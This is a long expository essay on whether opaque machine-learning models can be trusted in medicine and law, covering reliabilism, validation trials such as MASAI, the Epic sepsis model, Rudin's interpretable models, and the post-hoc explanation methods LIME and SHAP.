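*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) uses a version of reliabilism to argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an accurate model's output even if nobody can explain it. Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can describe that process. Most people know little about how their eyes work, but when they see a cup on the table, they are justified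 in believing it is there.

Computational reliabilism treats an algorithm as a process of this kind. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program called dose-AI that calculates doses of chemotherapy. If dose-AI is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that the dose it gives is right. Put roughly, the theory relies on the following comparison:

P(next result is right | reliable process) > P(next result is right | unreliable process that has been lucky so far)

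A short run of successes is weak evidence that a program is reliable. If 2,000 programs each guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, about two will get all ten right, since each has a 1 in 1,024 chance. Those two will still have only an even chance of getting an eleventh question right. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) therefore defines reliability as a tendency to give true outputs across a suitable range of cases, which is more than a good record so far.

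A hospital needs evidence that an AI system is reliable, and Durán and Jongsma call the sources of such evidence reliability indicators. They take four from earlier work on computer simulations. The first combines verification, which compares a program's answers with known solutions, and validation, which compares them with data from the world. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether a result comes from the core of a model or from a simplification its designers made. The third is the history of successful and failed implementations, from which developers learn which methods to reuse and which to avoid. One failure was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose badly tested software gave patients overdoses. The fourth is expert knowledge, including the judgment of doctors who cannot read code. In his 2025 chapter, Durán regroups the indicators under technical performance,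 the fit between an algorithm and established science, and scrutiny by scientists and the public.

High accuracy alone is therefore not enough for computational reliabilism. Durán's example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 ID photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network scored 0.954 on a common measure of accuracy, the area under the ROC curve. Given one random photograph from each group, it would rate the convicted or wanted person as more likely to be a criminal about 95% of the time. Durán describes this as classifying 95% of faces correctly, which is slightly different. He still counts the network as unreliable because crime depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge connects it to the distance between a person's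 eyes.

This verdict is sensible, but it depends on knowing that the network used only faces. Experts could reject the whole project without knowing which facial features the network used. The X-ray network is harder to judge because a chest film does contain signs of pneumonia. An expert who approves of the task still cannot tell whether the network is using the lungs or the hospital's mark. Durán and Jongsma seem to recognize this difficulty. They say computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but they also suggest adding transparency to the indicators and at one point call it necessary.

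They also separate believing an output from acting on it. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first, so its reliability cannot settle what they should do. A later restatement, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), therefore says that reliability provides "defeasible reasons" to use an output in deciding what to do, meaning reasons that other considerations can outweigh.

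Holm thinks this leaves too little information for decisions that doctors and patients make together. He borrows an example in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives. Durán and Jongsma reply to such worries that the doctor needs to explain the treatments, and that a system can offer several options with their risks. Their reply works if the system gives, say, the chance of recurrence under each treatment, since the woman could weigh those figures against what she values, but not if she wants to know which facts about her led to the ranking. Holm accepts that accuracy may be enough for decisions that are not shared.

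### Justification and discrimination

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people who demand interpretable models usually want something else that they can get by other means. According to Buijsman, she argues, much as Durán and Jongsma do, that decision-makers do not need explanations to be justified, because a sufficiently reliable process provides the justification.

She also considers the claim that people need to see inside a model to find out whether it discriminates, and answers that they can look at its results. If the X-ray network misses 10% of pneumonia cases among men and 20% among women, a hospital can discover the difference by counting the missed cases in each group. Developers can then correct it, for example by retraining the network with more weight on the cases it gets wrong. Counting is better than reading the model here, because even a formula that does not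 use sex as an input may work less well for women.

Counting errors by group has two weaknesses. The hospital must already suspect which groups to compare, and a small group may have too few cases to show a difference. The hospital also needs a correct record of who was ill. Hospitals often have such a record for pneumonia, but courts do not have one for crime.

### What validation has to include

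This view depends on the quality of the tests. London asks for rigorous independent testing, continuous monitoring afterwards, and openness about what affects a system's performance. Regulators would have to enforce these standards, and doctors would need to know more statistics.

Testing starts by naming a specific use, just as a drug's approval names the conditions it treats. A hospital might use the X-ray network to move suspicious films to the front of the radiologist's queue, or to clear normal films so that no radiologist reads them. If the network misses a case when sorting the queue, the radiologist still reads the film later that day, but if it misses one when clearing films, the patient goes home. Good results in sorting the queue would therefore not justify using the network to clear films. Similarly, a model that predicts who will die under normal treatment cannot be used to identify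 who could safely go without treatment. Confusing the two predictions was behind a well-known case involving pneumonia patients with asthma.

Testers should next try the network on films from hospitals not used in its training, with different machines and patients, and report the results separately for each hospital and patient group. They should also compare it with current care, since a network that misses 10% of cases is an improvement only if radiologists miss more than that. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, also recommend comparing it with simpler, interpretable models.

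Testing the network on old films measures only how often it agrees with the recorded diagnoses. To find out whether it helps patients, a hospital has to run a prospective trial, which follows new patients from the time they arrive. Ideally, researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the network and compare the two groups' outcomes. The hospital has to keep monitoring the network after the trial, because a new scanner or disease can make it less accurate even if its weights stay the same.

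### The Swedish mammography trial

The best example of such a trial is MASAI, which tested AI in Sweden's national breast cancer screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, AI software sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read the higher-risk ones. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

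The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. A screening programme that misses fewer cancers should have fewer interval cancers.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
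| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial did not establish the 12% fall in interval cancers that newspapers reported. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit both a substantial fall and a modest rise. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than 20%, and the trial narrowly met that target because 1.18 is just below 1.20. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial showed that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

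The counts in Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* are a reason for some caution about the sensitivity figure. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group (338 against 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up is not enough to distinguish the two kinds.

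MASAI is still strong evidence for the Validation View. It shows that a screening programme can use software to decide how many radiologists read an image, without explaining each decision to the woman concerned, and get results at least about as good with much less work. However, it tested software and radiologists together. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* points out that it also used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with mostly experienced radiologists. According to Telegraph India, the head of an Indian radiology company told Press Trust of India that such software would need new validation in India because equipment and image quality vary so much between hospitals. England began its own trial in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women due to take part over three years (CNA's *England launches world's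 largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026)).

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, without published evidence of this kind. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an outside evaluation that covered 38,455 hospital stays. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on the measure that Wu and Zhang used, where 0.5 is no better than chance, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all patients.

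Epic disputed the findings, but in 2022 it released a revised model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. In 2024 another team at the university found that the original model did little better than chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Much of the model's apparent skill came from picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

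The original model was a logistic regression, a fairly simple formula that Epic kept secret, although the episode is sometimes used as a warning about black boxes. The outside evaluation exposed the model's weakness without anyone having to explain individual alerts. Hospitals were wrong to rely on the developer's figures, and supporters of the Validation View condemn that as firmly as its critics do.

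### How a shortcut passes internal tests

Developers normally set aside some of their images before training and test the finished network on them. This internal test can reveal that a network has merely memorised its training images, but it is much worse at revealing a shortcut, because the images set aside contain the same shortcut.

Suppose the X-ray network's developers collect 1,000 films from each of two hospitals. The first treats sicker patients and prints a mark on every film, and 800 of its films show pneumonia. The second prints no mark, and 100 of its films show pneumonia. A network that flagged every marked film, whatever the lungs looked like, would correctly classify 800 films with pneumonia from the first hospital and 900 without it from the second, or 85% of the total. Its sensitivity would be 89% and its specificity 82%, and it would do about as well on a random sample set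 aside for testing. At a third hospital that prints no mark, it would flag no films and miss every case of pneumonia.

In this example the developers could have caught the problem by looking at each hospital separately, since the network flags everyone at the first and no one at the second. Real shortcuts are often less obvious. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out a false result by giving their photographs random labels and training the network again. Its accuracy fell to 48%, which is good evidence that it had not just memorised faces. But if the convicted people happened to smile less in their photographs, random labels would remove that connection too. The accuracy of a network that relied on smiles would therefore fall just as it would for a network that relied on a real difference.

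Abgrall and colleagues describe a case from the COVID-19 pandemic in which several networks seemed able to recognise the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave and others found that some were relying on the patient's position or on the letter that marks the right side of the film. They discovered this with post-hoc methods, including one that alters an image to show which features distinguish the network's categories. An outside test might have shown a drop in accuracy without revealing the cause. Even someone who thinks doctors don't need explanations therefore has good reason to want engineers to have them.

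An outside test can also miss a shortcut that works in many hospitals. If hospitals everywhere X-ray their sickest patients lying in bed, a network that uses this position as a sign of illness will pass the test in all of them. Abgrall and colleagues describe a related case, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and treated a visit from a priest as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. Its predictions may be accurate as long as staff call a priest for the same kinds of patients, but could fail if the hospital began offering visits to everyone. A defender of validation can answer that monitoring would catch the change, though some patients might be harmed before it did.

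A system that is accurate in one country may also not be accurate in another. Durán describes Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, as successful in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, however, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Its American results were therefore not enough to decide whether to use it in those countries, although the disagreement does not prove that the system was wrong. The local doctors may have had different drugs available or different views about acceptable side effects.

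### When the right answer is missing

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting intuition, valid cues and good feedback, apply both to a model and to the people who test it. The X-ray network meets both conditions fairly well. But if a hospital's records contain radiologists' opinions and no laboratory results, the test measures only agreement with radiologists, and a network more accurate than the radiologists would appear less accurate.

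The release score is much harder to test, because the records contain outcomes only for people whom judges released. Suppose 200 defendants have identical files. The judge releases 100 of them because relatives have come to court and promised to bring them back, and 10 of these miss a hearing. She jails the other 100, who have no such help. If released, 40 of them would have missed a hearing, but nobody can know that. A program given only the files would estimate the risk at 10%, and a test on the released defendants would confirm it. If the court followed the score and released all 200 defendants, 25% of them (50 people) would miss a hearing.

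The error can go in the opposite direction if judges jail people for reasons unrelated to risk. Economists have partly solved the problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, since many courts assign cases roughly at random. If two judges receive similar defendants and one releases more of them, researchers can observe how some of the defendants the stricter judge would have jailed behave after release. But they still can't observe how defendants whom every judge jails would have behaved.

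A second difficulty arises when a court uses arrests as a measure of crime. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 100 of 1,000 released defendants commit another offence. Police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily and arrest 60 of the offenders there, but only 30 in the other. A score fitted to arrests will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky (6% against 3%), and it will appear perfectly accurate when tested against later arrests. Krishnan's proposal to look for discrimination in the results fails here because policing has already distorted them. An interpretable formula would have the same fault, although a defendant could at least see that his address had counted against him. Missed hearings are a better outcome to predict because the court records them directly, but the record may not distinguish someone who fled from someone who missed a bus.

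A randomised trial avoids some of these problems by comparing whole groups. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave judges a risk score in a random selection of cases. They could then compare how many people the judges jailed with and without the score, and how many of those released got into trouble, without guessing what any jailed person would have done. Their early results showed that the score made little overall difference to the judges' decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. Even a trial that found a clear difference could not settle whether the change was worthwhile, for example if a score let a county jail 50 fewer people but led to five more missed hearings.

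### How far the view reaches in law

The law sometimes accepts reliability without explanation. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered when police may search a vehicle because a trained dog, which cannot give its reasons, has signalled that it contains drugs. The court held that good performance in a training or certification programme can be enough to trust the signal, provided the defendant can challenge that evidence. It gave less weight to the dog's record on patrol, because when a dog fails to react to a car that contains drugs, the police don't search the car and nobody learns of the mistake. The bail records have the same gap, which the court avoided in the dog's case by relying on controlled tests in which the trainers know where the drugs are.

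Some legal work allows tests of this kind. Before a trial, lawyers may have to search millions of documents for those relevant to the case. A program can sort them, and lawyers can read a random sample of what it rejected to estimate how much it missed. An American federal court approved such computer-assisted review in 2012. Lawyers do not need an explanation of why the program rejected a particular email, because they can read the email and decide whether it is relevant.

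Nothing comparable exists for many questions that judges decide, such as how long a burglar should spend in prison or which parent a child should live with. Experienced judges disagree about such cases, and no later event shows who was right. Developers could train a model on past sentences, but its accuracy would measure only its agreement with past judges, including any who were too harsh. A sentencing court can test a prediction that the burglar will offend again, subject to the problem with arrests, but not how much a given risk should add to his sentence.

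Buijsman connects the reliability view with an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, for whom a just procedure is one that leads to the right outcome often enough. Criminal trials are the usual example. They sometimes convict innocent people, but a conviction can still be justified if the court followed a fair procedure consistently. On this view, a well-tested model might also qualify as a just procedure. But nobody knows how often trials reach the right verdict, because there is seldom an independent record of who was guilty. Courts rely instead on safeguards such as defence lawyers, open evidence and appeals, which let people look for mistakes in a particular case. A release score without a trustworthy error rate would need its own safeguards, and a defendant can use them only if he knows enough about the score to dispute it.

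## The view that high-stakes decisions need models people can follow

A defendant can dispute a risk score most easily if he can calculate it himself. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that courts and hospitals should use interpretable models for important decisions instead of relying on opaque ones with explanations attached. She thinks such explanations cannot be fully trusted, and that for many problems an interpretable model predicts just as well as an opaque one.

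### Why an explanation cannot match the model

Many explanation methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the simpler model always gave the same output, nobody would need the opaque one. Wherever their outputs differ, the simpler model misdescribes the opaque one. For example, if the two agree for 90% of defendants, the explanation is wrong for one defendant in ten.

A court could catch those cases by comparing the two outputs, but not the cases in which both models give the same output for different reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history but not race. Both factors are correlated with race in the American data she has studied, so a second model that used race could imitate the first quite well. The second model would then give a false explanation, that a defendant was rated high risk because he is black.

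This argument is strongest against explanations meant to imitate a whole model. A narrower explanation can be true without standing in for the model. When a lender tells an applicant that two more years at her address would have changed the decision, the lender knows this is true because it has run the network with that change. Rudin thinks counterfactual explanations like this one are not enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because they don't help a judge combine a score with facts that the model lacks. COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case, doesn't account for how serious the current offence is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this.

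Complicated models also give staff more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries for each person. If staff get 1% of entries wrong at random, the chance of at least one error in a defendant's file is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For a model with five entries, the chance is about 5%.

### Many good models for the same data

Rudin's claim about accuracy starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film that shows one murder from four points of view.

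Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, show the effect on records that the American credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition. They trained seven kinds of model to predict from 23 facts who would default on a loan. An eight-layer neural network was right about 72.2% of the people in the test data, and an interpretable model was right about 73.8%. The other five scored between 69.7% and 73.1%. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation from one test to the next.

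The models used the 23 facts quite differently. The researchers scrambled one fact at a time and measured how much worse each model became. Scrambling the share of available credit a person was already using raised a logistic regression's error by 23%, but made no difference to the interpretable model that scored 73.8%.

If so many models do well, some of them are likely to be simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) makes this argument formally. It defines the Rashomon set as the set of models that do nearly as well as the best one. Suppose that every complicated model has a simpler one within a certain distance, meaning that the two give nearly the same outputs, as a staircase of short flat steps can stay close to a smooth curve. If the Rashomon set contains a complicated model and everything within that distance of it, it must also contain the simpler model.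 The more such regions fit into the set without overlapping, the more simple models it must contain.

Random variation in the outcomes, or noise, tends to enlarge the set. Two defendants with nearly identical files may behave differently after release. A complicated model can fit both outcomes in the training data, but if the difference was due to chance, fitting it won't help predict what the next defendant will do. Modellers who notice this switch to simpler models, many of which do about equally well because the same random variation limits their accuracy.

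The argument shows only that a simple model is likely to exist when the set is large, and someone still has to find it. Equally accurate models can also disagree about individuals, which is awkward for courts. A defendant may be high risk under one points score and low risk under another, and he can check the sum without learning why the court chose that score.

### How interpretable models work

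Doctors have written hundreds of points-based scores by hand. An invented one for the risk of dying from pneumonia gives two points for confusion, and one point each for being 65 or older, breathing at least 30 times a minute, and having a high level of urea in the blood. A formula turns the total into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − score))

A 72-year-old woman who is breathing 32 times a minute, with a clear head and normal urea, scores two points, so her risk is about 12%. If she becomes confused, her score rises to four and her risk to 50%. Her doctor may also know that she has a weak immune system. The doctor can see that the score leaves this out, so she can raise her own estimate of the risk.

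A computer can choose the points from data. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin developed with Berk Ustun, considers whole numbers from −10 to 10 for each factor and looks for the combination with the smallest total of

average error + λ × number of factors used

where a larger λ gives a shorter score. With 46 factors there are 21⁴⁶ combinations, a number with 61 digits, so the algorithm has to rule out nearly all of them without trying them. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a score by hand before RiskSLIM helped him.

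Another algorithm, CORELS, produces a short list of rules. Its list for Broward County, Florida, predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that its error rates there were similar to those of COMPAS. This result matters to courts that pay for COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about neural networks, because Rudin herself says COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Both models predict arrests, so faults in arrest records affect their predictions.

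Additive models are more flexible, because they give each factor a curve of its own. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used one to predict deaths from pneumonia. It has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where p is the probability of death, b is a constant, and each f is a curve that a doctor can look at on a screen. The curve for age is at about −0.25 for patients under 50 and about 0.35 for those aged 85 and over. The difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of dying by e^0.6, or about 1.8, if everything else is equal. Caruana and colleagues also let the model include a few pairs of factors, such as age and cancer, and displayed each pair as a coloured map.

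Curves and points make little sense for the brightness of a single dot in an X-ray. For images, Rudin's group builds neural networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of stored ones, called prototypes. To identify a bird, such a network might match the bird's head to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow in one training photograph and its throat to the throat in another. It multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds up the results for each species, and picks the species with the highest total. The user can see these similarities, which are part of the calculation that produced the answer. Barnett and others built a version for mammograms in 2021, using images on which radiologists had marked the edges of suspicious masses.

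### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known case for interpretable models comes from an American project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana and colleagues recount. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 on one set of records, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tested a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die from pneumonia.

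The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die matched the records, even though doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied them the treatment that kept their death rate low.

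The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without patients who had asthma, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually prompt care, and a network might have learned to send them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

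Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. The asthma pattern reappeared, and a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason. *GAM Changer* (2021) describes a pneumonia model with an odd age curve, in which the predicted risk jumped between ages 86 and 87 and was lower for people over 100 than for people 20 years younger. Doctors can smooth such a curve by hand. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that removes the effect of asthma. The model then treats a patient with asthma as an average patient, although her true risk without prompt care is probably higher.

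A test on old records would not have revealed the danger. The patients with asthma in those records had also been in intensive care, so a model that rated them low risk would have scored well, and correcting it could have lowered its score. Caruana (2017) concluded in a conference talk that an expert must be able to understand and edit a model before doctors use it on patients, however accurate it is in tests.

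London thinks the fault was that the researchers asked a question their data could not answer. The models correctly predicted who would die under the care that hospitals normally gave. The researchers wanted to know who would die without that care, but the records did not show in enough detail how each patient had been treated. With that information, London argues, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous for patients outside intensive care. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), which favours interpretable models, also states that adding the missing factor would probably reverse the pattern. London adds that a model that predicts deaths under normal care could still help to find patients who need more than normal care.

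London is right about the fault, but the researchers discovered it because they had a rule they could read. Without it, they might have guessed that treatment would distort the records, but not which patients it affected. A prospective trial could also have exposed the problem, but perhaps only after doctors had sent some patients with asthma home. The case is strong evidence that developers should train a readable model while they study their data, but weaker evidence that the model in daily use must be readable, since the researchers used readable rules to find a probable fault in networks nobody could read.

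### The cost in accuracy

The evidence that interpretable models predict nearly as well as others is strongest for tables of measurements. Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on the pneumonia records and on a much larger set of records, which they used to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The figures are areas under the ROC curve.

| Method | Interpretable? | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
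|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs came first on one task and practically tied for first on the other. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia records, so they performed roughly as well as the additive model.

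However, those networks had beaten logistic regression by 0.09 on the project's other dataset, and Breiman believed that accuracy generally requires complexity. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman was thinking of interpretable models that were too crude. A linear formula changes the predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount for every year of age, when the prediction should fall and then level off. Breiman's 1984 program also didn't build the best possible decision trees, because computers were too slow to search for them. For the FICO records, a modern program took about eight seconds to find a tree that has only seven end points and is right about 72% of the time. A hospital that tries only logistic regression may therefore see a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that a better interpretable model would remove.

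Being able to read a model can also help people make it more accurate. Rudin worked on a project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Electrical engineers could read the simple models and point out errors in the data, and correcting these errors improved the predictions considerably. However, most of this evidence comes from researchers who develop interpretable models, and they may have taken more trouble over their own models than over the ones they compared them with.

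Rudin accepts that very complex networks perform best on images and language. She attributes this to the lack of noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair and models can keep getting more accurate. Chest X-rays don't fit neatly into her theory. They contain far more detail than a table, but a hazy patch may be pneumonia in one patient and a scar in another. The pneumonia records included X-ray findings, such as fluid around the lungs, but the model received these as entries in a table.

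Rudin reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks her group built them from, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes a similar claim for networks that use case-based reasoning. The mammography version scored about 0.07 lower than radiologists, who scored 0.91. *The Allure of Simplicity* points out that it is unclear how an unrestricted network would have compared.

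There is less evidence for free text such as doctors' notes. *Neural Natural Language Processing for Unstructured Data in Electronic Health Records* (2021) called the trade-off a major challenge. Its first example of a model that avoided the problem was the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, which uses tabular data, not free text.

### Resemblance and cause

A network that compares an X-ray with stored examples may still leave a doctor without an explanation. Suppose it detects pneumonia because a patch of the new film resembles a patch from an earlier patient's film. The resemblance may come from the grain that one make of scanner leaves on its images, even if the radiologist sees haze in both patches and assumes that the network matched the haze. Nobody can read the layers of the network that compute the similarity, so the radiologist knows which patches the network matched but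 not what made them alike. Seeing the patches can still help engineers find some shortcuts, such as a match based on a corner of the film with the hospital's mark on it.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Thomas Grote doubts that there is a sharp line between these networks and post-hoc explanations. He asks whether a map of the important regions is any more faithful when designers build it into the last layers of a network instead of adding it on top. The built-in map is more faithful in one respect, because the built-in similarities help produce the output, but the layers below remain as opaque as before.

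A different risk with models that people can read completely is that readers will mistake an association for a cause. In Caruana and colleagues' model, patients whose blood urea nobody had measured were at lower risk, presumably because doctors did not order the test for people who looked healthy, so cancelling the test would not protect anyone. This mistake is easy to spot, but a manager who saw that chest pain was associated with lower risk might well decide that such patients needed less care. London warns that readable models encourage this overconfidence.

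Rudin agrees that an interpretable model need not describe causes. She writes that past crimes help to predict future ones but do not cause them. The FICO results support this, since models that rely on different facts and predict equally well cannot all show the causes of default. Doctors who edit a model face the same danger, because they may remove a surprising pattern that is real. Both *GAM Changer* and *Interpretability, Then What?* note that finding the true effect of age on pneumonia would take separate causal experiments and analysis.

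### When a less accurate model may be better

Patients may benefit from an interpretable model even when it is somewhat less accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) point out in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that patients' health depends on what doctors do with a model's output. People sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, and research cited in the paper links this to how opaque the algorithm seems.

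In the earlier screening example, the opaque model detected 90 of the people who were ill and the simpler one detected 85. Suppose doctors act on 80% of the opaque model's correct warnings and 95% of the simpler model's. They would then treat 72 of the ill people if they used the opaque model and about 81 if they used the simpler one. These percentages are invented, and if doctors acted on both models' warnings equally often, they would treat more ill people using the opaque one.

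London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", and Hatherley and colleagues apply the phrase to a blanket preference for accurate ones. They disagree with London less than this suggests, because they do not want hospitals to reject all opaque models and, like London, they want trials that measure what happens to patients. Part of their case is practical, since designers may have to satisfy doctors who prefer interpretable models even if that preference is itself a prejudice. The Swedish mammography trial suggests that radiologists can work well with opaque software on at least one task.

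Grote defends interpretable models on certain conditions. He doubts that a decision tree or a regression could replace a neural network that performs extremely well, so he puts more hope in networks with some interpretable parts, such as the one for mammograms. He would accept such a model scoring lower on tests if people understood reasonably well how it worked and it performed consistently across hospitals. An opaque model may perform very well in some circumstances and fail badly in others. But Grote wrote in 2023 that researchers had not yet established whether the mammography approach gives developers more control over a model or reduces diagnostic errors.

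Rudin suggests two rules for regulators. The stricter one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are. London's objection to less accurate models does not apply to either rule. Under the stricter rule, a court would probably have to replace an opaque release score with a points score or a short list of rules. A hospital could probably keep its X-ray network, though its radiologists would still want to know why a particular film scored 0.93.

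## Explanations produced after the decision

An engineer can investigate why a film scored 0.93 by changing part of it and running the network again. If covering the hospital's mark drops the score to 0.30, the mark affected the score. Many post-hoc methods automate this kind of experiment, while others calculate how the score would respond to very small changes. None of them reduces accuracy, because the hospital keeps using the same network. The best-known kinds are simple local stand-ins for the network, Shapley values, heat maps and counterfactual explanations.

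### A simple stand-in for one film

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME does not try to imitate the whole network. It builds a simple formula that imitates the network only for inputs similar to the one in question. For an X-ray it works as follows:

1. LIME divides the film into patches, perhaps 50 of them.
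2. It makes many copies of the film, each with a different random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the network on every copy and records the score.
4. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
5. It fits a formula that adds up a number for each visible patch, and limits the formula to a few important patches.

In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

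Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum covers all the altered copies z, f(z) is the network's score for a copy, g(z) is the formula's score, π(z) is the weight for similarity, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using too many patches.

Suppose the formula gives 0.60 to the corner with the hospital's mark and 0.03 to the hazy patch in the lung. An engineer who saw those numbers would have good reason to suspect a shortcut.

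LIME can explain a decision only in terms of the patches it greys out. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No single patch makes a photograph sepia, so greying out patches won't reveal the rule. LIME could also miss a network's reliance on the grain that one make of scanner leaves across the whole film. The formula may fit badly if the network combines patches in complicated ways, though LIME can measure how badly.

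### Dividing the risk between two facts

Suppose a network estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing. Fact A is that he has missed a hearing before, and fact B is that he has a pending charge. The network's estimate is 10% for people with neither, 30% with A alone, 20% with B alone, and 60% with both. This defendant has both, which raises his estimate by 50 percentage points, and an explanation has to divide those points between the two facts.

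How much each fact adds depends on which one comes first:

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20 points | 30 points |
| B first, then A | 40 points | 10 points |
| Average | 30 points | 20 points |

The averages are Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how partners could fairly divide what they earn together. For n facts, the value of fact i is

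φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs through every set of facts that leaves out i, |S| is the number of facts in the set, and v is the model's estimate from those facts alone. With two facts both weights are ½, so A receives ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 30.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the explanation method SHAP on this formula. They showed that, among explanations that add up a number for each fact, only Shapley values meet three requirements. The numbers must add up to the model's output. A missing fact must receive zero. If the model changes so that a fact adds at least as much as before in every combination, its number must not fall.

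These requirements are sensible, but the result is easy to misread. The 30 points are the average contribution of A, the missed hearing, over both orders. Removing the missed hearing from the defendant's file would lower his risk by 40 points, to 20%, the figure for people with only a pending charge. He might instead take the 30 points to mean that his risk would have been 30% without the missed hearing.

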